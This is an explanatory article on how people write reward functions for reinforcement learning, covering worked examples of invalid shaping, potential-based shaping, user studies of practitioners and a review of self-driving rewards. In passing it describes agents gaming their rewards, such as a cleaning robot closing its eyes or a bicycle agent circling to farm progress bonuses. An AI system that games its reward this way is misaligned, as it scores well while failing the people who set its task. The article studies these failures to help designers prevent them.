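# Reward design by non-experts in reinforcement learning, and the cost of retraining a policy

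## What a reward function does, and why retraining needs one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. After each action, a formula called the reward function gives the system a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to increase the total. A person has to write the reward function. Researchers have used the method to train Go programs, stratospheric balloons, walking robots and language models. Many of them have never had to write a reward function, because most research uses standard benchmarks that come with one, as Roy points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Anyone who applies the method to a new task, or tries to repair a system that has stopped working, has to supply their own.

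Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, imagine a household robot that its makers trained on ceramic and metal mugs. When its new owner asks for a glass mug, the robot crashes. The makers can retrain the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, with more reinforcement learning. They can instead ask the owner to demonstrate the right movements many times, and train the robot to copy them (imitation learning). Or they can ask the owner for something easier, such as whether it matters that the mug is glass, and use the answer to generate extra training examples.

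Peng and colleagues develop the last of these options. They briefly dismiss retraining because it "is expensive and requires the user to be an expert at reward design". They support this claim by citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of how machine learning systems cause accidental harm. They do not test the claim themselves, since their experiments concern the alternative.

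The citation supports only part of the claim. Amodei and colleagues show that rewards go wrong easily. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes; if the designer rewards it for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward without doing what the designer wanted. They add that such problems can require a lot of extra engineering work even in existing systems, but they don't estimate the cost. Contrary to the claim about expertise, they suggest that wrong objectives come more from general causes, such as a robot's partial view of the office, than from the incompetence of individual designers. If that is right, experts will get rewards wrong too, and hiring one will help an owner less than the claim implies.

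### From rewards to behaviour

At every step the system is in some state, which is a description of its situation. For a robot, the state might include where its arm and a mug are and whether its gripper is closed. The policy, usually a neural network, takes the state and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to what happened. One action and its result make up an environment step, the usual unit for measuring a system's experience. An episode is a whole run, from the start until the task ends or time runs out.

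Training does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards in an episode, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Roy's rule of thumb is that the system looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Since the same action can have different results each time, the algorithm maximises the average return over many episodes.

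Retraining repeats this process under new conditions. The policy acts, the reward function scores the result, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Without a reward, the algorithm cannot distinguish a better policy from a worse one. But the designer does not need to know how to do the task. Roy counts this as a great advantage of the method, because a person only has to be able to rate solutions, so a system can end up better at the task than anyone who trained it. By this description, an ordinary owner seems able to write a reward, since most people can tell whether they have been brought the right mug.

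### One number with two jobs

A reward function must both specify the task and guide the learning, and Roy observes that these two aims often conflict.

Suppose a robot should pick up a cup and deliver it to a table. The most faithful reward gives 10 for a delivery and nothing for anything else. This is a sparse reward, meaning one that comes only on success. It is easy to write but hard to learn from, because the robot gets no feedback until it delivers a cup by chance. A robot with four possible actions has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 steps. If only a tiny share of those end in a delivery, the robot may practise for a very long time and learn nothing.

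A designer can make the reward dense by also rewarding intermediate behaviour, so that learning goes faster. This is called shaping. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the standard textbook advice against it as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The paper also explains why designers break this rule. When most of the value of a drive lies in whether the car arrives, and that is known only after many minutes, designers are strongly tempted to add rewards along the way.

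Suppose, then, that the robot still gets 10 for delivering the cup, and now also gets 1 for every step that ends with the cup in its hand. The numbers look sensible. Delivery pays ten times as much as holding, and a robot must hold a cup before it can deliver one. Let γ be 0.99. If the robot holds the cup for five steps and delivers it on the sixth, the return is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4 + 10 \times 0.99^5 \approx 14.4$$

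If it never lets go of the cup, the return is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

Holding the cup forever is worth about seven times as much as delivering it. Shorter delays also increase the value, since holding for $n$ steps and then delivering is worth $100 - 90 \times 0.99^n$, which rises with $n$. A perfect learning algorithm would therefore train this robot never to deliver. A reward function like this is invalid because the policy that is best for the reward is not one of the best policies for the task.

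The mistake comes from how the designer's two numbers combine with γ, so it can't be seen from those numbers alone. The designer may have left γ at the software's default. At γ = 0.9, holding forever is worth exactly 10, and the robot has no reason to prefer one length of delay to another. At γ = 0.8, holding forever is worth 5, and the same reward works as intended. Cutting the bonus to 0.05 per step would also fix the mistake at γ = 0.99, because holding forever would then be worth 5. But if someone later raises γ to 0.999 so that the robot looks further ahead, holding forever will be worth 50 and the mistake will return.

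An invalid reward can also seem to work at first. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping may speed up learning but lower the best performance the system can reach. The cup robot would learn to grasp much sooner than one with the sparse reward, so a designer who watched only the first hour of training would be pleased with the result.

### Hints that cannot change the task

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the best-known failure of this type. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a system that was learning to ride a bicycle extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward again and again without arriving. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential Φ(s), a rough score of how promising that state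 is. For each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, the system then receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the amount

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In effect the system earns something when its situation improves and pays it back when the situation worsens. What makes this safe is how the payments add up over an episode. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last term cancels the first term of the step before. The same happens at every later step, so that after $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

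$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses it to show that shaping doesn't change which policy is best. The policy has no influence on the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the task goes on indefinitely and the potential stays bounded, the other term shrinks to zero because γ is less than 1. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same constant.

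To fix the cup robot's reward, the designer can drop the bonus for holding, keep the 10 for delivery, and give the state "cup in hand" a potential of 5 and the states "cup not in hand" and "cup delivered" a potential of 0. Picking up the cup now earns 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95, an immediate signal that grasping is useful. Each further step of holding loses 0.05, and delivery earns 10 but loses 5. With discounting, a robot that holds the cup forever eventually loses the 4.95 it gained at the start, and one that picks the cup up and puts it down again also nets zero.

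| Behaviour | 10 for delivery, 1 per step of holding | 10 for delivery only | 10 for delivery, plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup, deliver on the next step | 10.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Hold for five steps, then deliver | 14.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Hold for fifty steps, then deliver | 45.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Hold forever | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree everywhere, though the robot in the last one gets feedback from the moment it first grasps the cup. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the ordering of policies stays the same even if the potential is incorrect. Bahrpeyma adds the converse, that among bonuses that depend only on the individual move, no other form is safe in every environment.

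Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the final state of an episode must have a potential of zero, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and no step follows the last one to do this. The condition applies even when the software cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the designer forgot it and gave "cup in hand" a potential of 15, with a cut-off after 20 steps. A robot still holding the cup at the cut-off would keep a discounted bonus of 0.99²⁰ × 15, or about 12.3, more than the 9.9 for prompt delivery. The robot would again do better by holding the cup than by delivering it, the fault that potential-based shaping is meant to prevent.

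The theorem also does not guarantee that shaping speeds up learning. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the return they expect from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for a common family of these algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the starting estimates. Shaping can therefore start the learner with poor estimates. Müller and Kudenko tried the best possible potential, the true value of every state, on a simple grid of 25 by 25 squares. The system learned quickly with starting estimates of 0, but with starting estimates of 1 or −1 it had not settled on a solution after 100,000 steps.

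Perhaps for these reasons, potential-based shaping has not replaced the riskier method. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses that carry no guarantee. The guarantee of potential-based shaping also covers only the hints. If the basic reward leaves out something the owner cares about, such as not spilling the coffee, shaping will not correct the omission.

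### Whose expertise, and what has changed

The phrase "expert at reward design" covers different kinds of knowledge. A practitioner trained in reinforcement learning knows to check how much reward a policy would earn by holding the cup forever. A domain expert knows the task but not the method. A driving instructor, for example, can list what makes a drive good or bad but has no reason to have heard of a discount factor. A lay user has no training in either. Peng and colleagues are concerned with lay users, and they argue that end users are best placed to say which features of a task matter to them. A lay user may well know best what the reward should express, yet be unable to put it into numbers that work. Knox and colleagues say that reward design is hard "especially for people without considerable experience", but they call the evidence for this anecdotal.

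How much of this knowledge a repair requires depends on what went wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and Peng and colleagues divide it into two kinds. In a state shift, the system encounters something new, such as a goal that is orange instead of red or a cat in the room. In a reward shift, the user wants something other than what the training rewarded. For example, a robot that learned to fetch apples may now serve someone who would be happy with any fruit.

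After a pure state shift, the old reward may still describe the task correctly. Retraining then requires new experience but no new formula, provided that someone can still compute the reward in the new place. A factory simulator provides the exact position of a mug, but that information isn't readily available in a kitchen. After a reward shift, the old formula describes the wrong task and someone has to write another, so the claim that the user must be an expert is much more plausible. It isn't obvious from a failure which shift caused it. If the owner considers the glass object a mug, the robot failed because of a state shift. If the owner wanted a mug and considers the object a cup, there is a reward shift, because the material is part of what the owner wants, and more practice at grasping glass will not help.

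### The parts of the cost

"Expensive" needs taking apart too. Roy describes reward design as a manual cycle of trial and error in which every revision requires training a system until it stops improving, and calls the process "slow and costly". The price of one training run is therefore only one factor in the bill:

$$\text{total steps} = \text{steps per run} \times \text{revisions} \times \text{candidates} \times \text{repeats}$$

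Revisions are the successive versions of the reward. Candidates are the variants a designer tries side by side within one revision, for example with different bonus sizes. Repeats are runs of the same candidate from different random starting points. Designers need them because the result of a single run depends partly on chance.

These factors multiply. Suppose one run takes 10 million environment steps, and the designer makes five revisions with four candidates each and trains every candidate three times. That makes 60 runs and 600 million steps. A single physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need almost six days for one run and nearly a year for all of them. In a simulator, many copies of the robot can practise at once, faster than real time, but this requires computing time. A warm start, which begins training from the existing policy instead of random values, can reduce the steps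 per run but not the number of revisions.

The hours people spend grow with the number of revisions and hardly at all with the number of training steps, because somebody has to write each version of the reward, watch what the trained system does with it and work out what to change. Cheaper computing therefore leaves most of this labour in place. A designer who works out beforehand that holding the cup forever is worth 100 saves a full revision, which in this example means twelve training runs, as well as the work of finding out why the robot never puts the cup down.

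## Thirty trained practitioners and a simple grid world

Knox and colleagues suspected that reward design is hardest for people without experience, but had only anecdotal evidence. Three of them later helped test people with some experience. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for a very simple task. Fewer than half wrote one that was valid in every version of the task.

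The researchers also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Fifteen had used a reward someone else had written, at least as a starting point. Seven had found the trained system exploiting a loophole and rewritten the reward to close it.

### The Hungry-Thirsty task

The test task is adapted from one that Singh, Lewis and Barto used in 2009. A simulated animal, the agent, lives on a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 squares with a few walls. Food is in one corner and water is in another. At each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for a single step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but thirst has a 10% chance of returning on every later step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is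 the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

The best policy is easy to describe: go to the water when thirsty, and otherwise go to the food and eat. The reward is simple too, since it depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. A designer therefore has to choose just four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
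| **Not hungry** | c | d |

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] copies the task metric exactly. It is sparse because the agent gets nothing until it first eats. Singh and colleagues searched for the reward that worked best in a version of the task without a time limit, and found [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. This reward is dense. A hungry agent loses less per step once it has drunk, so it can start to learn that water is useful before it finds food.

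### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues first asked whether a reward that works well in one set-up also works well in another. By a set-up they mean an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Write M(r) for the task metric that a policy reaches after training on reward r. A reward r₁ is overfitted to the set-ups D₁ on which its designer tried it if some other reward r₂ does worse there but better across the wider range D:

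$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M(r_1)] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M(r_2)] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M(r_1)] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M(r_2)]$$

𝔼 denotes an average over the set-ups and randomness. The definition is based on ordinary machine learning, where a model can fit its training data closely but do badly on new data.

To look for overfitting, the researchers took 5,196 versions of [a, b, c, d] and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the expected return from each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed free of hunger during training. Then they changed one setting, repeated the training and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks for every pair of rewards whether both rankings put them in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated.

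Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and lowering it from 0.99 to 0.5 gave 0.04. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates in the table, gave 0.11. So a reward that beats another at γ = 0.99 also does so at γ = 0.8 only slightly more than half the time. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], an extreme case, agents averaged about 47 hunger-free steps per episode at γ = 0.8 and about 6 at γ = 0.99, over 1,000 further training runs at each setting.

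These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. With only ten runs per reward, chance affects each ranking a lot, so even two rankings from identical settings would not agree perfectly. Changing γ can also make a valid reward invalid, as it did for the cup robot, which is a different fault from overfitting. But the rankings hardly agreed even when only the learning rate changed, and the learning rate does not affect which policy is best.

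To compare algorithms, the researchers took 107 rewards that participants in the human study had written and that were valid in easy layouts. They trained agents on each reward with Q-learning and with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and the correlation between PPO and A2C was 0.25. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents averaged 46 hunger-free steps per episode and A2C agents practically none. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed to about 28 against 3. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

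So someone who retrains an old system with a newer algorithm can't assume the old reward will still work well, even if the task is the same. Checking this takes a lot of computing time. One neural-network agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train, so the researchers cut the list of rewards to 107. Training ten agents on each of the 5,196 rewards with a single algorithm would have taken one machine 108 days, even at three minutes per agent.

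### What the participants wrote

In the human study, each participant worked in a programming notebook, where they chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. The notebook plotted the true task metric and the return under the participant's own reward, and showed a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants thought aloud, and after 55 minutes they submitted their best combination. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 people worked on the larger grid and struggled so much that the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller one.

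To judge whether a submitted reward was valid, the researchers calculated a nearly optimal policy for it, using the participant's own γ, and compared that policy's hunger-free steps with those of the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. They did not rely on training, because a valid reward can still produce a bad agent if training goes wrong. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. With food and water in diagonally opposite corners, only 14 (47%) were valid. These were 4 of the 12 rewards on the large grid and 10 of the 18 on the small one.

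Some participants may never have seen the layout that broke their reward. The notebook drew a new layout for each agent, and only 4 of the 12 possible layouts use opposite corners. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of missing all four, and their flawed reward would then have passed every test they ran. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as a full description.

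Twenty-nine of the 30 participants shaped their reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one. They could not have used potential-based shaping, which rewards transitions between states, because the notebook accepted only a fixed reward for each state.

Participants tried about four different rewards each, and many kept editing after finding a valid one. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted it. Participant P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. DDQN agents averaged 28 hunger-free steps per episode with the first reward and 0.2 with the second.

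The 68% is less solid than the validity figures because a reward could easily be counted as overfitted. The researchers retrained on each of a participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted the submitted reward as overfitted if any abandoned one beat it by four hunger-free steps per episode with any of the three. For a participant with four rewards, this meant nine comparisons, and losing one was enough, however well the submitted reward worked with the algorithm the participant had chosen.

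### Why P25's agent never eats

According to the transcripts, 83% of participants rated how good it is to be in each state and used the ratings as rewards. Only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

P25 was one of the majority. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, because P25 judged it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. That is reasonable, since a thirsty agent can't eat. These values describe well how pleasant each state is, but the best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

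To see roughly why, suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the worst case on the small grid. An agent that drinks on every step is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step.

Now take an agent that commutes between water and food. On a lucky trip, thirst doesn't return before it reaches the food. The trip then goes as follows:

- Nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty, earn 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
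- Thirst returns with a 10% chance per step, so the agent eats ten times on average. Nine of those meals leave it neither hungry nor thirsty, for 9 × 1 = 9. The tenth leaves it thirsty, for −0.35.
- Nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty, cost 9 × 1 = 9.
- One drink earns 0.3.

The total for a lucky trip is 2.65 points in 29 steps, or 0.09 per step, which is less than a third of what the drinker earns. The chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, about 39%. On the other 61% of trips, the agent has to turn round before it has eaten anything. If thirst returns on the fifth step, for example, the agent loses 4.5 points over 11 steps. Averaged over all trips, a commuting agent loses about 0.08 points per step.

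Repeating the estimate with other rewards and a shorter distance gives these averages per step. They ignore discounting, which is a fair approximation when γ is close to 1.

| Reward | Drink forever | Commute, 3 steps apart | Commute, 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Singh and colleagues [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| P23 [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
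| P25 [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |

P23's reward works when the food is close and fails when it is far away, as Booth and colleagues also found. For P25's reward, the two policies are nearly tied even at the shortest distance.

If P25 had changed the 0.3 reward for being hungry but not thirsty to 0, drinking forever would have earned nothing but would still have beaten commuting. At nine steps, commuting would have averaged −0.20 per step, because the −1 penalty would still have applied on the long walks back. To make commuting better, P25 would have had to penalise being hungry but not thirsty by more than about 0.32, or else reduce the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty. With both values at 0, commuting averages about 0.20 per step and the reward works. Participant P5 noticed the effect of the walk back and said the penalty was too large "because the agent knows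 it will be penalized on the way back".

Practitioners who knew the principle did not always apply it. P23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, since the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but still assigned that state a reward of 0.5.

### Students, one hour and one task

Booth and colleagues call their participants experts, but one course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. The 30 participants were 17 PhD students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. The study shows that people trained in reinforcement learning still make these mistakes, but it can't show how many the training prevented, because no lay people or domain experts took part. The only hint of how untrained people would do comes from Knox and Stone, who reported in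 2015 that non-experts who give a learning system feedback by hand are short-sighted in a similar way.

The conditions were harder than real work in some ways and easier in others. Participants had under an hour, no colleagues to ask and no published reward to copy, though 15 of the 24 practitioners in the survey had used one. But they had only four numbers to choose, and they could watch an exact measure of success while the agent trained. Booth and colleagues point out that such a measure is hard to specify for many real tasks.

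The 53% failure rate is therefore specific to this task and this group, and might not apply to engineers who have months to work on a robot. The cause of the failures is more general. Every reinforcement learning algorithm of this kind maximises a sum of rewards, so anyone who rates states one at a time risks P25's mistake on any task.

### Why people reach for shaping

Nearly all the participants shaped their rewards without needing to, and an older study suggests a possible reason. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, asked 51 people to speed up learners that already had a correct reward. Forty-eight were computer science students with little experience of reinforcement learning, and three were programmers experienced in the field. The researchers concluded that both groups find shaping the most natural way to speed up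 a learner. The alternatives were merging similar states by hand and writing a rule for how similar two situations are, so that the learner can apply one experience to both.

Thirty-two of the students wrote shaping rewards and had 45 minutes for each method. Half of them worked on Pursuit, a game in which two predators chase prey across a grid. Fifteen of these 16 students wrote rewards that improved on learning without shaping. During training, their predators took 45 steps on average to catch the prey, compared with 144 without shaping. Nearly all the students gave the predators a bonus for moving towards the prey.

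The other 16 worked on a version of the video game Super Mario, and 11 of them failed to improve on the unshaped learner. The equivalent bonus in this game rewards moving right, towards the princess, but does not teach Mario to avoid enemies and gaps. A test run also took up to half a minute, instead of a few seconds, so participants spent a few of their 45 minutes waiting for results.

The students' ratings only partly support the conclusion about shaping. For Pursuit, they rated shaping's suitability at 7.1 out of 10, about the same as merging states (7.3). For Mario, they gave it 4.7, the lowest of the three methods. The researchers also assigned the methods, so Booth and colleagues' study, where people used shaping unprompted, is better evidence of what designers choose to do.

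All three experts succeeded with shaping, but each worked on a different game and had no time limit. The Pursuit expert spent about three hours on each method, and the Mario expert spent about two hours on shaping. Most of that effort seems to have gained them little. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen shaping functions and found the first was the best. The Mario expert's best was his first or second, and he said his later ones got worse as he spent more time on them.

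### Scoring a reward before training

P25's mistake is easy to see once somebody compares the returns of two whole runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of one run of behaviour. A person who knows the task looks at pairs of trajectories and says which is better. A program then adds up the reward for each trajectory and checks whether the better one also has the higher return. The score is again Kendall's correlation, in a form that allows for ties:

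$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for full disagreement to 1 for full agreement.

The paper illustrates this with a driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A reckless driver who arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Reckless driving therefore ranks above staying parked under this reward, while most people would rank it below. The four behaviours form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five of them, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

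Calculating the score doesn't require training or knowing the correct reward. Potential-based shaping does not change the score as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. For P25, two recordings from the nine-step layout would have been enough. Without discounting, P25's reward gives 60 points for 200 steps of drinking and about −17 for 200 steps of commuting.

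Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, using the Hungry-Thirsty task and rewards drawn mostly from Booth and colleagues' participants. Each person saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and then repeatedly chose between two finished rewards. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. A chart of the disagreements raised this only slightly, to 95%. Their reported mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 7. Three people made no mistakes even without the score.

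This was a favourable test. Participants only had to choose a reward, not write one. The ranking came from the task metric, which stood in for a human expert, so the score already largely indicated the better reward, and participants could do well by picking the one with the higher score. The test also left out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

In a second, more demanding study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates set the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. The reward has eight weights, for things like distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashes. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips, and participants watched 15 of these pairs. All participants could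 see the return of each trajectory under their current weights, and six also saw the score.

Afterwards the researchers trained agents on each person's final reward. With the score, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of tests on average, and without it in 20% (p = 0.042). Participants with the score also reported about 30% less workload. They did not save much labour, since they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. In groups this small, one person can move the average by up to 20 percentage points, so the individual results say more:

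| Final score | Saw the score? | Landings on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | 99% | 89 |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.68 | no | 0% | 8 |
| 0.64 | no | 99% | 86 |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | no | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | no | 0% | 54 |
| 0.24 | no | 0% | 79 |

The three rewards with the lowest scores had plain errors. Two gave the lander points for moving away from the pad, and the third gave it 20 points for crashing. A low score is therefore a useful warning, although one of the three people who wrote these rewards saw a score of 0.42 and submitted the reward anyway. Scores above 0.6 are much less informative, because success rates in that range vary from 0% to 100%.

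The person with 0.73 and 17% had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. That reward ranks most pairs of clips correctly, but it gives the lander no feedback on the way down and doesn't distinguish the pad from the ground beside it. A designer has to ensure both that a reward describes the task and that an algorithm can learn from it, and the score measures only the first.

Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the eight weights instead of a person, using a smooth version of the score that an algorithm can maximise directly. From the same 148 comparisons, it found rewards whose agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on rewards from people who saw the score. Agents trained on the reward that comes with the Lunar Lander software landed there 100% of the time. With this method, a domain expert only has to say which of two clips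 is better, but someone still has to choose the eight features that the weights apply to. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) addresses that choice with a guided procedure for getting from a description of the task to the quantities worth rewarding. Its authors hope it will lead to an interactive tool for people with no training in reinforcement learning.

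## Published reward functions for self-driving cars

Many published reward functions for self-driving cars have faults similar to those in the rewards that practitioners wrote for the Hungry-Thirsty task. Those practitioners had under an hour and no colleagues to ask, while research teams that publish driving systems face neither restriction. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to their authors, and could estimate returns for nine. Seven of those nine rewards give a higher return for crashing halfway to the destination than for leaving the car parked.

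### Why a drive is hard to score

Any licensed driver can tell a good drive from a bad one, but turning that judgement into a single number is difficult. The number has to account for progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone nearby. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these differently, and driving customs vary between regions. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure which of two reward functions serves all these people better. A trip's success is also known only when the trip ends.

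Even a reward based only on progress can give the same score to services of different quality. Suppose the reward is the share of the route that the car covers. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores 0.5 on average. A service that cancels half its trips and completes the rest also scores 0.5, though Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer it for their own commutes. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. Some outcomes already have a price. For example, the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million per life in 2020 to value small reductions in the risk of death.

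### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks a designer can make on a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not an outcome | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference ordering | A clearly worse trip has a higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
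| Risk tolerance | Driving pays off at a crash rate nobody would accept | The other 2 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | The trained system repeats a bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome people care about, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
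| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the system behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Thirteen papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Designers rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. These rules usually describe good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to keep clear of a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

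Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely. None of the eight separated the hints from the goal or discussed a safe method such as potential-based shaping. Only one discussed harm from the hints, reporting that cars in a racing game did not take the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends writing a reward for the outcome first and adding any hints as a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training and see whether the return from the hints keeps rising while the return for the outcome falls. Designers still mix the two. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses a single function that rewards speed and penalises distance from the lane centre.

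### A crash that scores higher than staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Anyone would rank the second trip higher.

The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 shows how the ranking can go wrong. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane. By Knox and colleagues' account, wrecking the car completely costs another 0.00002 points. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes after 500 metres therefore keeps nearly all the points it has collected, while a parked car gets nothing. These are Knox and colleagues' estimates for six of the nine rewards:

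| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a town in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing a roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Choosing manoeuvres for a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Following a route at a set speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

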